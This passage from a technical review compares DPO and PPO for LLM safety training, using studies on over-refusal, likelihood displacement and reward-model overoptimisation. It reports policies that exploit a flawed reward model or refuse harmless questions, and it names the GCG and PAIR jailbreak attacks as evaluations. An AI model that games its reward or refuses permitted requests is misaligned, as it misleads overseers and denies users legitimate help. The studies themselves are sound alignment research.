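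Evidence about DPO is similarly indirect. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, describe it as widely adopted for production-scale models and note that OpenAI lets customers use it to fine-tune GPT-4.1 models. That doesn't show whether OpenAI itself used DPO to make those models safe.

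## What happens when both are trained on the same data

The leading laboratories publish too little to settle the dispute, so the most direct evidence comes from academic experiments that give both methods the same labelled preference pairs. These experiments compare the methods as developers would use them. But only PPO learns from new responses generated during training, so the experiments can't separate the effect of those responses from the effect of the algorithm unless they also include iterative DPO, which learns from new responses too.

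### From 55.4% to 99.9% with the same loss

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, ran an early comparison that included iterative DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instructions, then trained it on the Safe RLHF preference data. They labeled the more helpful response in each pair as preferred if both were safe, and otherwise the one that annotators had ranked as safer. They scored the trained models' responses with Safe RLHF's official reward and cost models. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, the model that the Safe RLHF project released, which scores zero.

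| Training | Helpfulness | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | 99.7% |
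| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | 99.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

PPO's lead over DPO, 99.5% to 55.4%, is less decisive than it looks because this version of DPO skipped the preliminary fine-tuning that Rafailov and colleagues recommend for pairs from another model. When Xu and colleagues did something close to this, by first fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses, DPO's safe-response rate rose to 71.8%, while PPO's rose by only 0.1 points.

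Filtering helped DPO more. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses raised the safe-response rate by nine points and also made the model much more helpful. Removing pairs of two safe responses as well left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so every update favoured safety. The safe-response rate reached 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by more than five points. The drop is to be expected, because the researchers had ordered only the pairs of safe responses by helpfulness.

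For iterative DPO, the model with extra fine-tuning generated new responses, and a learned reward model labelled them. Each later round used the latest model as the reference. Two rounds were enough to match PPO on safety.

These results strongly support the view that the data matters more than the algorithm for safety. The DPO loss was the same in every DPO run, yet the safe-response rate ranged from 55.4% to 99.9%. Helpfulness is harder to explain this way. Iterative DPO and PPO both learned from the policy's own responses and a learned reward model, but iterative DPO finished 4.65 points behind. PPO may have gained from using the size of the scores as well as their order, or from refreshing its responses far more often, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

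### The filter behind the headline result

In their main comparison on Llama 2, Xu and colleagues used the 95.8% model to represent DPO. Its helpfulness was −2.86, compared with 1.69 for PPO, and they concluded that both methods reduce harm but PPO gives more helpful responses. However, of these two models, only the PPO model was trained on the pairs of safe responses, which carry much of the helpfulness signal.

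An appendix to the same paper gives results for PPO with the same filters:

| Training pairs | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

With both filters, DPO was about as safe as PPO and far more helpful. The PPO model often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues explain that its reward model had learned only about safety, and refusing is always safe. A reward model can therefore be as sensitive to missing data as DPO is, and PPO may exploit the gap in the data more thoroughly than DPO does.

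The table isn't a perfectly matched comparison either. In the first row, PPO started from the Alpaca model and DPO from the one with extra fine-tuning, which should have helped DPO. When PPO also started from the model with extra fine-tuning and used all the pairs, it reached 4.47 for helpfulness and 99.6% for safety, and no version of DPO came close on both measures at once. So PPO produced the best model in the study. The evidence that DPO is less helpful at a similar level of safety is much weaker, because the headline comparison used unequal data.

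Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 to 28. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45 to 29 over DPO and by 38 to 33 over iterative DPO. These are small leads on 100 prompts, and Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful, so the results are weak evidence about safety.

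### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A more recent comparison favours DPO. In a student research workshop paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the original LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. All four methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same mixture of 9,686 general pairs and 10,796 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which PPO's reward model picks the best of 16 responses from the fine-tuned model, with no further training.

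They tested the models on harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which resemble the training prompts, and from two less familiar sets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table gives the false acceptance rate, with sampling at a temperature of 1.0:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
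| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO clearly outperforms PPO on the first two sets. On DataAdvisor, the difference is negligible, at four prompts in a thousand. At a temperature of 0.1, PPO did better on DataAdvisor, with 0.4% against DPO's 2.6%, while DPO kept its lead on the other two.

Results on the familiar prompts alone would have been misleading about the other methods. KTO did slightly better than PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, but on DataAdvisor it answered about a third of the harmful prompts, while PPO answered one in fifty. ORPO did even worse, which Janiak and colleagues suggest may be due to the supervised fine-tuning term in its loss.

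The best-of-16 result helps show what PPO adds to its reward model. On DataAdvisor, using the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the fine-tuned model still left a false acceptance rate of 73.9%, presumably because many prompts drew few or no safe responses. PPO with the same reward model lowered the rate to 2.0%. PPO can make a rare safe response more likely, then sample and reinforce more responses like it.

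DPO may have done well partly because Janiak and colleagues limited the safety data to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Xu and colleagues' data had the same composition after they applied both filters, and there too DPO was marginally safer than PPO. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headline results suggest. Janiak and colleagues also included general instruction pairs, which supplied a helpfulness signal that Xu and colleagues' filtered data lacked.

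PPO's false refusals rose steeply as the model's KL divergence from the reference model grew, so Janiak and colleagues tuned the KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6. At a temperature of 1.0, the final PPO model wrongly refused between 0.9% and 5.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the test set, and the DPO model wrongly refused between 0.4% and 2.2%. Those prompts were ordinary instructions, so the figures don't show how either model would handle harmless questions that sound dangerous.

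Meta's Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses by comparing each with a reference answer. For the two less familiar sets, the same model had drafted the reference answers, which people then reviewed and corrected. This could have biased the judgements towards responses in the model's own style, but they matched human annotators' labels for false acceptance 98.4% of the time, so the bias is unlikely to have created differences as large as those between DPO and ORPO.

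The choice of base model is a bigger concern. The researchers repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2, without PPO, and KTO did much better than DPO. Its false acceptance rates on the three sets were 1.7%, 16.9% and 15.8%, compared with DPO's 7.3%, 42.4% and 42.1%. If changing the base model can reverse the order of two direct methods, DPO's lead over PPO on one old LLaMA model is weak evidence of a general advantage.

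### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with the full Safe RLHF procedure. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned Alpaca-7B model and used the preference data from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

SafeDPO orders and discards pairs by the same rule used to train the 80.8% model in Xu and colleagues' study. The beta and learning rate were also the same. The main addition was the safety margin, which Kim and colleagues set to 10 for this comparison.

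| Judge | SafeDPO: safety | Safe RLHF: safety | SafeDPO: helpfulness | Safe RLHF: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (share of responses) | 0.943 | 0.932 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| Cost and reward models | 96.9% | 89.0% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 96.6% | 8.1 | 7.7 |

The human ratings are effectively a tie. Five annotators labelled two responses from each model to each of 100 questions, and the difference in safety amounts to about two responses out of 200. The gap was larger with the automatic judges. On the 798 test prompts, the cost model classified only SafeDPO's response as safe in 72 cases and only Safe RLHF's in 9.

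Chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain that gap. Kim and colleagues repeated both methods with three random seeds. SafeDPO's average cost was −6.23, with a standard error of 0.13, and Safe RLHF's was −2.66, with a standard error of 0.63. The larger error suggests that a developer who can do only one run takes a bigger risk with Safe RLHF, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

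Helpfulness ratings depended heavily on the judge. Humans rated the fine-tuned model the most helpful of the three they compared, at 0.868, because they were told to call an answer helpful if it did what the user asked, even if it was harmful. GPT-4 gave that model 4.25 out of 10, well below either safety-trained model, because it tended to rate harmful answers as unhelpful. To reduce this effect, Kim and colleagues had the newer GPT-5.1 compare only pairs in which both responses were safe. It preferred SafeDPO's response about 60% of the time and Safe RLHF's about 40%. This comparison is better evidence of how useful SafeDPO's safe answers are than the overall scores, although it comes from a single judge.

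The XSTest results show what SafeDPO gave up. GPT-5.1 judged the responses to the benchmark's 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions, and counted partial refusals as over-refusals:

| Method | Safe responses to unsafe questions | Over-refusal on safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
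| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SACPO with merged weights | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless questions. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users ask harmful and harmless questions. In a product where harmless questions vastly outnumber harmful ones, users could notice the extra refusals more than the drop in unsafe answers.

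SACPO also trains in stages without PPO, and its results are very close to Safe RLHF's, so direct training doesn't necessarily cause over-refusal. SACPO's developers supplied the finished models, however, so the starting points weren't identical. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to its strict constraint, which may make the model cautious in borderline cases. The large safety margin is another possible cause. A smaller margin might keep most of the safety with fewer refusals, but they report XSTest results for only one SafeDPO model.

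### When the starting model is already safe

The models in these studies answered many harmful prompts before preference training, so they had plenty of room to improve. By contrast, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, began with Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that already scored 91.8 on their safety measure. That measure averages results on XSTest and ToxiGen, a toxicity test. They trained the model with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, none of which concerned only safety.

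| Preference data | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers' votes on chatbots) | 67.3 | 79.4 |

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO scores 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, on average. That lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, and across the other four datasets DPO is ahead by a negligible 0.2 points. In a repeat with UltraFeedback on Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 91.7 and PPO 91.4, both slightly below the model's score of 92.8 before preference training.

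The researchers suspect that the Chatbot Arena volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses, so training on their votes should make a model less safe. Safety fell by 24.5 points with DPO and 12.4 with PPO. Both methods improved instruction following by a similar amount, so PPO's smaller drop wasn't simply a result of learning less from the data. The KL penalty on freshly written responses may have kept PPO closer to the safe behaviour it started with. This result gives a developer with preference data of doubtful quality some reason to favour PPO, but it comes from only one dataset, which a developer could also leave out.

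The choice of data affected safety much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, safety scores ranged from 58.1 to 93.1, while switching between DPO and PPO never changed the score by more than 12.1 points. They also found that the quality of the preferences mattered more to general performance than the quality of the responses. This supports putting the data first, but suggests that the labels matter at least as much as who wrote the text.

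### Judges that resemble the reward model

A judge that resembles the reward model used in PPO may reward the same quirks. Kim and colleagues checked this by grading their models with two sets of judges from the Safe RLHF project. The older judges had nearly the same training data, architecture and settings as the reward and cost models in Safe RLHF. The newer judges, which they used for their main results, were less closely related to those models.

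| Judges | SafeDPO: helpfulness | Safe RLHF: helpfulness | SafeDPO: safe responses | Safe RLHF: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, close to Safe RLHF's own models | 1.3 | 10 | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Newer | 4.6 | 4.2 | 96.9% | 89.0% |

The two helpfulness scales differ, so only the order within each row is meaningful. Safe RLHF was the most helpful of all the methods by a wide margin with the older judges, but slightly less helpful than SafeDPO with the newer ones. Their order on average harmlessness also reversed, but SafeDPO had the higher share of safe responses with both sets of judges.

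This casts doubt on the helpfulness lead that Xu and colleagues found for PPO. They used the official Safe RLHF models available in early 2024 as judges, and trained PPO's reward model on the same dataset as those judges. The judges were therefore not independent of PPO's training, even though they weren't used in it. The safe-response rates deserve more trust, because they depended less on the choice of judge in Kim and colleagues' check.

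Related judges don't explain every disagreement. When Chittepu and colleagues ranked Safe RLHF above SafeDPO on Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o-mini gave the same ranking as the related judges. Their study used a different model and different test prompts, so the order may really have been different.

### Unequal tuning and small models

PPO has more settings than DPO, and researchers who favour it tend to put more effort into tuning it. Xu and colleagues normalised PPO's advantages, used large batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. They trained for five passes over the data and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out data. For DPO, they trained for two passes, tried several batch sizes and reported the best result.

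Tuning PPO made little difference on Anthropic's dialogue data. Basic PPO scored 0.706 on an outside reward model, and the fully tuned version scored 0.718. DPO scored at most 0.611 across the values of beta that the researchers tried. Tuning mattered much more for programming. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory problems before PPO, 18.0% after basic PPO, and 44.4% after the tuned version. A poorly tuned PPO baseline can therefore make reinforcement learning look harmful on tasks where it helps.

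Kim and colleagues had the opposite incentive, since SafeDPO was their own method. They tried margins from 0 to 50 for SafeDPO but ran Safe RLHF with its published settings, apart from the reduced batch size of 8. This may have put Safe RLHF at a disadvantage. Raising the batch size from 64 to 512 didn't change PPO's reward in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, so the smaller batch may have done little harm, but nobody has tested the effect of a batch size of 8.

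All the comparisons here between PPO and direct methods used Llama models with about 3 to 13 billion parameters. SafeDPO's safe-response rate stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with no clear trend. Kim and colleagues didn't run Safe RLHF at the other sizes, so the gap between the two methods could widen, close or reverse in a larger model.

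## How each method can drift from the intended behaviour

In theory, DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same best policy. But training has to find that policy from a few thousand comparisons, and a dataset may rank only two of the vast number of possible responses to a prompt. DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody compared, and a reward model can score such responses incorrectly.

### Responses outside the data

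Xu and colleagues formalised the worry about DPO by proving that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. If a developer fits a reward model to a dataset as well as possible and then uses PPO to find the policy that maximises the shared objective, that policy also minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. But PPO could never produce some of the other policies that minimise the DPO loss.

The first half of the theorem follows from the algebra behind DPO, because the implicit reward of the best policy for a reward model fits the preference pairs exactly as well as the reward model does. Any policy that PPO can reach by exploiting a faulty reward model is therefore also a solution for DPO.

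For the second half, Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and one preference pair, in which response 1 beats response 2:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose response 1 is preferred to response 2, nobody has judged response 3, and the reference model gives the first two equal probability and the third none. If the policy gives response 1 a probability of p and response 2 a probability of q, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (q/p)^β). The loss is zero whenever q is zero and p is above zero, so a policy trained with DPO can give response 1 a probability of only 0.1 and response 3 the other 0.9. PPO's best policy only rescales the reference probabilities, so response 3 stays at zero.

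The example depends heavily on that zero probability. A language model gives every response some probability, and the derivation of DPO assumes this. Suppose the reference probabilities are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with beta at 0.1. A reward model that overrates response 3 by only 0.61 relative to response 1 then leads PPO to the same bad policy, which gives response 3 a probability of about 0.9. The single preference pair does not rule out such a reward model. When the reference model gives every response some probability, the two methods can therefore reach essentially the same policies, and the theorem no longer distinguishes them.

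The theorem also describes where training could end, but training starts from the reference model and stops after a few passes. If each response had its own adjustable score, the DPO gradient would raise the score of response 1, lower that of response 2 and leave that of response 3 unchanged. Raising the first score by 2 and lowering the second by 2 gives probabilities of 97.9%, 1.8% and 0.3%. Response 3 becomes less likely, and further training moves the policy towards PPO's answer.

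Real networks use the same weights for all responses, so an update meant for one response changes others. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in no preference pair from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of these responses, but PPO still found the right policy because it samples such responses and applies the KL penalty to them.

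Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same fault after ordinary training from a fine-tuned starting point. Their toy model chose one of three actions at each step, much as a language model chooses tokens. They fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence and then trained it on a single preference pair. With DPO, IPO and SLiC (a direct method that stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1), substantial probability moved to sequences outside the pair. This drift can therefore occur in ordinary training, even though the theorem proves less than it appears to.

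Conflicting labels make it easier for a DPO-trained policy to drift from the intended behaviour. If half the annotators prefer a refusal, half prefer the harmful answer, and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that produces each response half the time therefore has the same loss as one that produces each 0.1% of the time and something else the other 99.8% of the time.

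The worst failure in Xu and colleagues' experiments occurred in programming rather than safety. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of competition programming problems before preference training, when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts. PPO raised this to 22.4%. After one pass of DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

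Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two responses, it can fall while the preferred one becomes less likely. The table shows this for the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer in the earlier worked example, with beta at 0.1:

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rises | −20 to −18 | −15 to −25 | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Refusal falls | −20 to −30 | −15 to −37 | 1.2 | 0.26 |

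In the second row, the refusal has become about 22,000 times less likely, but the loss is the same. Together, these two exact texts started with only about three ten-millionths of the total probability. The effect on the model's behaviour depends on whether its many other ways of refusing also become less likely, and on which responses become more likely instead.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that the loss tends to favour pushing responses down because a logarithm changes faster at low probabilities. Raising a response from 10% to 15% adds 0.41 to its log-probability, while lowering one from 10% to 5% removes 0.69. Also, the refusal's log-probability can rise by at most 20 before the refusal is certain, which is worth 2 points of margin, while the harmful answer's log-probability can fall without limit.

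Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, consider likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred response's probability, benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To find the simplest case, they trained models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

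| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Sure (other spellings), Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | No (with a space), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | No (other spellings), Yes, Yeah |

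The first row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the last two, training a model to prefer "No" made "Yes" more likely.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and compares this with a similar list for each token. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's numbers minus the dispreferred token's. Suppose "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1), where the first number stands for negation and the second for plainness. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +4. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most. The two trained tokens share their negation, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of it. (Training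 also adjusts the tokens' own numbers, which can partly offset this.)

### Training on two refusals

Safety data contains many pairs in which both responses are refusals. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful prompts, and had each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

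Training with DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No part of the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop wasn't a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

This result counts against the view that self-generated pairs are best for safety, because the model had generated these pairs itself and a labeller had compared the two responses in each, as in the most successful method that Wang and colleagues tested. When Razin and colleagues used responses from a varied set of other models, with human labels, displacement didn't occur and refusal rates didn't fall. A model's own responses are probably most useful while it still refuses inconsistently. Once it nearly always refuses, it can learn little from a pair of its own responses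 except which wording of a refusal to avoid.

To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score compares H⁺, the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred response, with H⁻, the same sum for the dispreferred one. A higher score means the model's embeddings of the two responses are more similar. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. On subsets of 512 general preference pairs, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more when scores were higher, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits separating the two texts, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the falls.

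Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. This fix therefore discards at least 85% of the safety pairs. The remaining pairs tend to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so simply selecting pairs of that kind may give much of the same benefit. The problem may also help explain why Xu and colleagues' DPO model became safer when they removed pairs of two safe responses. SafeDPO keeps those pairs for the sake of helpfulness, which exposes it to this problem, though its safety results suggest that the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response had a stronger effect.

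*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* suggests that "semantic spillover", in which an update for one response changes the probability of related responses to other prompts, also contributes to displacement. Spillover may make displacement worse in large datasets, but the single-prompt experiments show that displacement can happen without it.

### When a fall is harmless

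A fall in the probability of the preferred responses during DPO isn't always a fault. Developers often fine-tune a model on these responses first, so the reference model already matches them closely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the responses' average log-probability then has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, because any change worsens the match. In their summarisation experiments, quality rose at first as the preferred summaries became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen past a certain point.

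How much displacement matters therefore depends on how many good responses there are. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO damaged mathematical reasoning. Few responses to a maths problem are correct, so lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one. A harmful prompt has many acceptable refusals, so a fall in the probability of one may be harmless if another refusal gains it. Developers can't tell from the training loss which responses gained probability, so they need to sample responses and read them, or have a judge do so.

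### Over-optimising a reward model

PPO typically drifts through over-optimisation, in which the policy's scores from the reward model keep rising while its responses get worse. It has no term that lowers the probability of the preferred response in a pair, because it doesn't train on the pairs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this drift at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

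For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. On this curve, a policy loses everything it gained once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. A developer who sees only the smaller model's score has no sign that the peak has passed.

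Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise noticeably more.

The KL penalty helped less than its role in the theory suggests. It made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given divergence the score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, but warn that the result may depend on their settings. This weakens the argument that the penalty gives PPO special protection against drift, since a developer can stop DPO early too.

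In safety training, over-optimisation can look like success. If a reward model has learned only that refusals are safe, it gives its highest scores to a policy that refuses everything, and the safe-response rate alone would not reveal the problem. Collecting new labels on the latest policy's responses, as Safe RLHF did over three rounds, directly targets the reward model's current mistakes, but each round requires thousands of human judgements.

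### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its output can still improve and then get worse, as it can in reinforcement learning from a learned reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries, and the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from the reference model. With a low beta, which allows more movement, most models performed best after only a quarter of the first pass over the data.

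The curve from OpenAI's study fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted quality well, so a developer who waits for the loss to stop falling may train for far too long. Xu and colleagues made two passes over the data with DPO, and Kim and colleagues made three with SafeDPO. If safety follows a similar curve, an earlier checkpoint might have been better, but results from summarisation are weak evidence that it does.

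In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with DPO, the smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest did so less. The policy's size hardly mattered in the PPO result. It probably matters more in DPO because the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging the policy improves the reward model too. Rafailov and colleagues didn't run PPO, so their experiments don't show which method gets worse faster.

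### Anchoring the preferred response or limiting the margin

The simplest fix for displacement is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the preferred response likely. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The loss also still pushes the policy to make dispreferred responses less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 with such a term, while that of dispreferred responses fell to −14.2, so almost the entire margin came from making dispreferred responses less likely. The trained model got worse at some tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish which part of the loss was responsible.

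Other methods change the balance between the two responses. *ACPO* (2026), for models that read images, mainly pushes down the dispreferred response and holds the preferred one steady. The preferred response's implicit reward ended near +10, compared with about +2 under DPO. SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), uses a different measure of divergence from the reference model. In one setting, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in DPO's first training pass kept losing it through the fourth, compared with 4.2% for SquaredPO. In another, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. These results show that the methods control displacement, but not that they make a model safer.

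IPO limits the margin by penalising any distance from a target of 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that it kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same beta, and their largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. But limiting the margin doesn't prevent both responses from becoming less likely. With beta at 0.1, if the refusal's log-probability falls by 10 and the harmful answer's by 20, the margin is exactly 1. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement with IPO in their single-token experiments.

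### Rebalancing each pair

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute poor generalisation to preference pairs in which the model understands one response much better than the other. They measure understanding by mutual information, the amount by which the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the tokens of a response. For example, if the average uncertainty per token is 3 without the prompt and 1 with it, the mutual information is 2.

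Researchers split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into a balanced half, with small differences in mutual information, and an unbalanced half, with large ones, then ran DPO on each. The unbalanced half produced larger margins in training but less safe models. The Mistral-7B model trained on the balanced half did better by 1.3 points on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and by 4 points on the unsafe questions in XSTest. These gaps are small, but they again show that a larger margin need not mean a safer model.

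Their method, B-DPO, gives a smaller weight to the change in whichever response the model understands better. If I⁺ and I⁻ are the mutual information of the preferred and dispreferred responses, the weights are

preferred: 2(I⁻)^α / ((I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α)

dispreferred: 2(I⁺)^α / ((I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α)

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. Zhao and colleagues use 1.5. With I⁺ at 2 and I⁻ at 1, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of each update the same as in DPO.

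The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered safely, with Qwen3-14B judging the answers. GCG adds a string of machine-chosen tokens to the request. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting the request until the attack succeeds or runs out of attempts.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | XSTest, unsafe questions | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None added | 80.5% | 82.5% | 97.4% | 58% |
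| | DPO | 84.0% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 76% |
| | B-DPO | 92.0% | 84.5% | 98.6% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 47.1% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 32% |
| | DPO | 70.3% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 72% |
| | B-DPO | 73.5% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | None added | 67.5% | 80.5% | 75.4% | 44% |
| | DPO | 78.9% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 56% |
| | B-DPO | 85.6% | 87.5% | 90.9% | 58% |

B-DPO beat DPO in every comparison, though some leads were tiny. PAIR used 50 requests, so B-DPO's two-point lead on Vicuna amounts to one response. The clearest gain was in Mistral's resistance to GCG, which DPO had reduced. Computing the mutual information added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour run, and scores on school mathematics hardly changed. But Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on all four measures.

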